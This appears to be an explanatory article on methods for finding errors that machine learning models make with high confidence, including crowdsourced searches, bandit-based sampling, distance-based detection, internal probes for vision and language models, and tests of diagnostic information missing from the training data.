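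In the eye-video example, 100 of the 10,000 patients who got the same confident answer had a stroke. A random sample of 300 would include three strokes on average. The number of errors would hardly look unusual, but anyone who checked what the patients actually had would notice a disease that isn't among the model's possible answers.

Finding errors about which a model is certain requires information the model didn't use, such as a repeat scan or the patient's later diagnosis. Checking randomly chosen cases avoids the selection problem that affects autopsies.

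Random checks are very inefficient when serious errors are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a program that looks for hate speech on web pages. Suppose that 1 page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and that the program correctly classifies 95% of the pages with hate speech and 95% of those without. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one with hate speech that the program missed, because only about 20 of them would contain hate speech and the program would miss about one of those.

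Companies often sample equally from each level of confidence instead. This finds more errors, but mostly ones about which the model was already unsure.

### Paying people to fool a model

Attenberg and his co-authors paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find web pages that a program would misjudge. Workers earned up to 50 cents for a page if the program was completely confident and wrong about it, and less if the program had been unsure. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, decided what each page really contained.

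In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the program classified as hate speech, because these were easier to find. The researchers then created a separate task for finding offensive pages that the program classified as harmless.

They tested the final version on one program for hate speech and another for adult content. The hate speech program was wrong about 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the program had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. (These percentages leave out any pages that workers looked at but didn't submit, so they may overstate how much effort the method saves.)

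The method relies on people knowing something missing from the training data. Most people can recognise an unusual form of hate speech, but far fewer could find an eye video that the stroke model misclassifies, because they would need to know which sign of a stroke the model does not use.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers a better starting point. A program works out simple rules that approximate the model's confident answers, and the workers look for exceptions to a rule.

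### White dogs labelled as cats

An algorithm can also direct the search for such errors. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour perfectly separates the dogs from the cats in these pictures, so the model may learn to use colour alone. If so, it will confidently label a white dog as a cat.

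Their algorithm starts with all the images that the model called cats with more than 65% confidence. It groups images that have similar features and similar confidence, then picks one image at a time for a person to label. After trying each group once, it scores the groups as follows:

score = share of checks that found an error + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of checks so far and n is the number in that group. The second term is large for groups that have had few checks. The table shows how this works after 100 checks, with made-up numbers. (The full version also gives less weight to older results as a group runs out of unchecked images.)

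| Group | Checks | Errors found | Share of errors | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 1.06 |

The next check goes to group C, because ten checks are too few to rule out many errors there. If further checks of group C find no errors, its score drops and the search returns to group A.

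In a test with photographs of cats and dogs, this search found errors more efficiently than checking images at random, checking the least confident answers, or checking the images least like the training data. It checked few white cats, which the model had seen in training, and many white and brown dogs, which the model had not seen.

The search works only if confident errors cluster and the available features can describe the clusters. For example, the photographs still showed the dogs' noses, though the model relied on colour. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without such features, no algorithm could do better than checking predictions at random.

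Grouping the vertigo patients by the eye model's internal values would not separate those with strokes from the rest. Measuring how well the patients' eyes line up in the original videos could separate them, but someone would first have to think of doing that.

### Do newer searches find more confident errors?

*FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) tested a newer method of finding confident errors on seven public datasets. It counted an answer as a confident error if the model was at least 90% confident in it and it was wrong. The method ranks cases by combining the model's confidence with other signals, such as how closely a case resembles the training data and whether small changes to the case alter the answer. The table shows the share of confident errors a reviewer would catch by checking the top-ranked 20% of cases. Checking a random 20% would catch about 20% of them.

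| Data | Best earlier method | Best version of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11% | 73% |
| Bank Marketing | 21% | 74% |
| MiniBooNE | 31% | 67% |
| Nomao | 65% | 73% |
| Magic Telescope | 8% | 22% |
| Spambase | 47% | 44% |
| Phoneme | 51% | 33% |

Most of the improvement in the first three results seems to come from the 90% cutoff. On those three collections, a version that used only the model's confidence caught 80% of the errors on average, compared with 72% for the full version. The confidence-only version presumably learned to pick answers just above 90%, where errors are more common than at 99%. Without any measure of confidence, the method caught 37%.

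The largest cluster of confident errors in each of these collections also closely resembled the training data, and small changes to the cases barely affected the model's probabilities. Most of these errors therefore looked like ordinary cases, and a search for unusual cases would probably miss them.

Another recent search tests AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used 824 recorded attempts by an agent at 70 airline booking tasks. They weighted failures by their consequences, so an irreversible mistake counted five times as much as a failed search for information. With 50 attempts, their method found 86% of the weighted failures that perfect foresight could have found, while spreading the attempts evenly over the tasks found 25%.

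A much simpler rule, which favoured tasks with serious consequences and a high failure rate so far, reached 82%. The method also counts every failure on the same task as a new discovery, so a high score doesn't mean it found many different faults. It looks for all failures, whether or not the agent was confident.

### Speech and silence mistaken for coughs

A model's internal values can reveal some errors that its confidence does not. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied a cough-detection program that could help doctors follow a patient's lung disease. On 12,161 test recordings, it reported 3,168 coughs, of which 1,269 were false alarms. The researchers listened to 186 of these false alarms. About 61% were speech, such as people counting or saying letters, and 9% were silence.

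The program was often confident about these sounds. Running it 20 times with random parts switched off didn't reveal its errors, because it was on average more certain when it was wrong than when it was right.

The researchers then averaged the program's internal values for coughs it had correctly detected in a separate set of recordings. For each new recording, they measured how far its values lay from that average, allowing for how much the values normally vary. The average distance was 45 for real coughs and 63 for false alarms. Ranking recordings by distance separated false alarms from real coughs with an AUROC of 0.86.

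A cutoff that kept 90% of the correctly detected coughs would have discarded 65% of the program's false alarms and raised the share of reported coughs that were real from 60% to 80%.

But the researchers chose that cutoff after seeing the correct answers for the test recordings. When they chose it on the separate set instead, the share of real coughs detected in the test set fell from 71% to 21%. They had also used the coughs in the separate set to compute the average, so those coughs lay unusually close to it, which made the cutoff too strict. Choosing the cutoff on a third set of recordings should avoid this problem, although a hospital with different microphones might still need its own cutoff.

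The distance also helped find missed coughs. Among recordings the program had called "not a cough", those closer to the average were more likely to be coughs (AUROC 0.82).

This worked because the program's internal values still separated most speech from coughs, even though its final step labeled both as coughs. It could not work for the stroke patients in the eye example, because the internal values for them match those for the other patients.

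### A probe for confident failures

Developers who have examples of a model's errors can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise them from the model's internal values. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) trained a probe for VGGT, a model that works out from photographs where the cameras were and what the scene looks like in three dimensions.

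VGGT badly misjudged the camera positions for 35% of the 903 difficult pairs of photographs used in the experiment. The probe was tested only on categories of photographs absent from its training data. The table gives the AUROC for ranking failures above successes.

| Pairs of photographs | VGGT's own confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| The half about which VGGT was most confident | 0.70 | 0.90 |

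One pair of images showed the same gate from the air and from the ground. VGGT was more confident about this pair than about 74% of the others, but its estimate was far off, and the probe flagged the pair. If a system had accepted only the half of the pairs that the probe rated safest, 3.8% of its answers would have been failures, compared with 12.4% if it had accepted the half with the highest confidence.

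VGGT's confidence is at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because it describes points in the scene rather than camera positions. But a classifier trained on all of VGGT's outputs did no better than that confidence (0.78 on all pairs), so the probe must have used information that the outputs leave out.

VGGT first processes each photograph separately, and the researchers' probes on those early stages never scored above 0.65. The score rose sharply only partway through the later stages, which combine the two photographs. A developer who tested only the early stages would have concluded that VGGT's internal values contained little sign of its failures.

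A probe can also miss a kind of failure that was rare or absent in its training examples. In indoor scenes, VGGT often misjudged the direction of very small camera movements. On a set of failures that were nearly all of this kind, the original probe scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, while a new probe trained on indoor scenes scored 0.91. The information was available, but the original probe had not learned to use it. Probes therefore need examples of the errors they are meant to catch, and developers may have none for an error that nobody has noticed.

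### Can probes catch language model errors?

Probes can find information that a language model's answers don't show, although sometimes there is an easier way to find it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The conclusion followed in half of the cases, but the model said "yes" every time. A probe on the model's internal values separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

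The probe was hardly necessary, because the gap between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" also distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.89. The model always gave "yes" the higher probability, but the gap was usually larger for valid conclusions. Requiring a larger gap before accepting a "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

In a second task, the model read a list of moves on a grid and had to say whether a stated final position was right. On long lists, the probe scored only 0.58. The model had probably not worked out the position, so its internal values contained almost nothing for a probe to find.

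Errors from a strong but misleading association are also hard for probes to detect. A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "Chicago" because the two names often appear together. The same association would correctly answer a question about where he taught law. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated these errors from others by blocking the model's access to the name in the question. If the model's predictions changed a lot, they concluded that the answer depended on an association with the name.

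On a Llama model, methods that used internal values or confidence were poor at detecting errors based on associations (AUROC 0.48 to 0.69), but detected other errors well (0.86 to 0.93). The internal values mainly reflected whether the model was recalling something about the person, which it did both when it made these errors and when it answered correctly. Errors based on associations were only about 16% of the wrong answers, but they were much more common in questions about well-known subjects, which people probably ask about most.

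### A clinic without a CT scanner

All these methods fail if the available data cannot distinguish the errors from correct answers. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) describes a community clinic that treats patients with a cough and shortness of breath. Most have asthma or pneumonia, but a few have lung cancer. The clinic has no CT scanner, so its doctors record the cancers as asthma or pneumonia. A model trained on these records learns nothing about lung cancer, and even checking its answers against the records would count the missed cancers as correct.

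Zhang and his co-authors propose three steps:

1. A first model gives a diagnosis when it is confident and sets the other patients aside.
2. If it sets too many aside, the clinic tries several new tests on a sample of patients and chooses the most useful one.
3. A second model, which also uses the new test, reassesses the patients whom the first one set aside. Those about whom it is still unsure may have a disease that the records don't mention.

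In the second step, the model gets a penalty of 1 point for each wrong diagnosis and less than half a point, for example 0.3, for each patient it sets aside. Suppose a CT scan separates the patients with cancer from the others, and the clinic recorded half of the cancer patients as having asthma and half as having pneumonia. A model that guesses between these two labels will disagree with the records half the time, for an average penalty of 0.5 per patient. The penalty for setting these patients aside is only 0.3 each, so the model does that. The clinic chooses the test with the lowest total penalty. To save money, it can drop the worse half of the tests after each round.

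The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits, using several sets of measurements of each image and giving some of the digits wrong labels. When the model started with the least useful measurements, adding a new set raised accuracy from 57% to 87%. When it started with the most useful ones, adding a set did not help (accuracy was 93% before and 92.5% after).

### Confident answers without a scan

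The method's first step treats the model's confident answers as safe and accepts them, so the patients they concern never get the new test. The method therefore misses the hardest case, in which the model is confident and wrong because it lacks the distinguishing finding.

The assumption is reasonable if doctors record the cancers sometimes as asthma and sometimes as pneumonia, because the mixed labels make the model unsure. In a test with motion sensors, the researchers similarly labelled jogging as either walking or running at random. But doctors may make the same mistake each time. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same symptoms, 970 with pneumonia and 30 with cancer, and the clinic records all of them as pneumonia. The model will be almost certain that each has pneumonia, and the first step will accept every answer.

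*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts from students' use of online material whether they will pass a mathematics course. Most students in its training data already knew a lot of mathematics, so those who spent little time on the videos usually passed. The model then confidently predicts that a struggling student who also spent little time on the videos will pass, and the teachers don't step in. A short test of prior knowledge could have revealed the problem, but nothing about the prediction suggests that the student needs one.

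Zhang and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that without it, the problem could be solved only if an expert could name the right disease from the clinic's limited information. But the clinic could also send some patients elsewhere for a scan. If it chose 100 of the 1,000 patients at random, it would have about a 95% chance of including at least one with cancer. About 97 of the scans would show no cancer, but even one that did would prove that some patients recorded as having pneumonia have something else.
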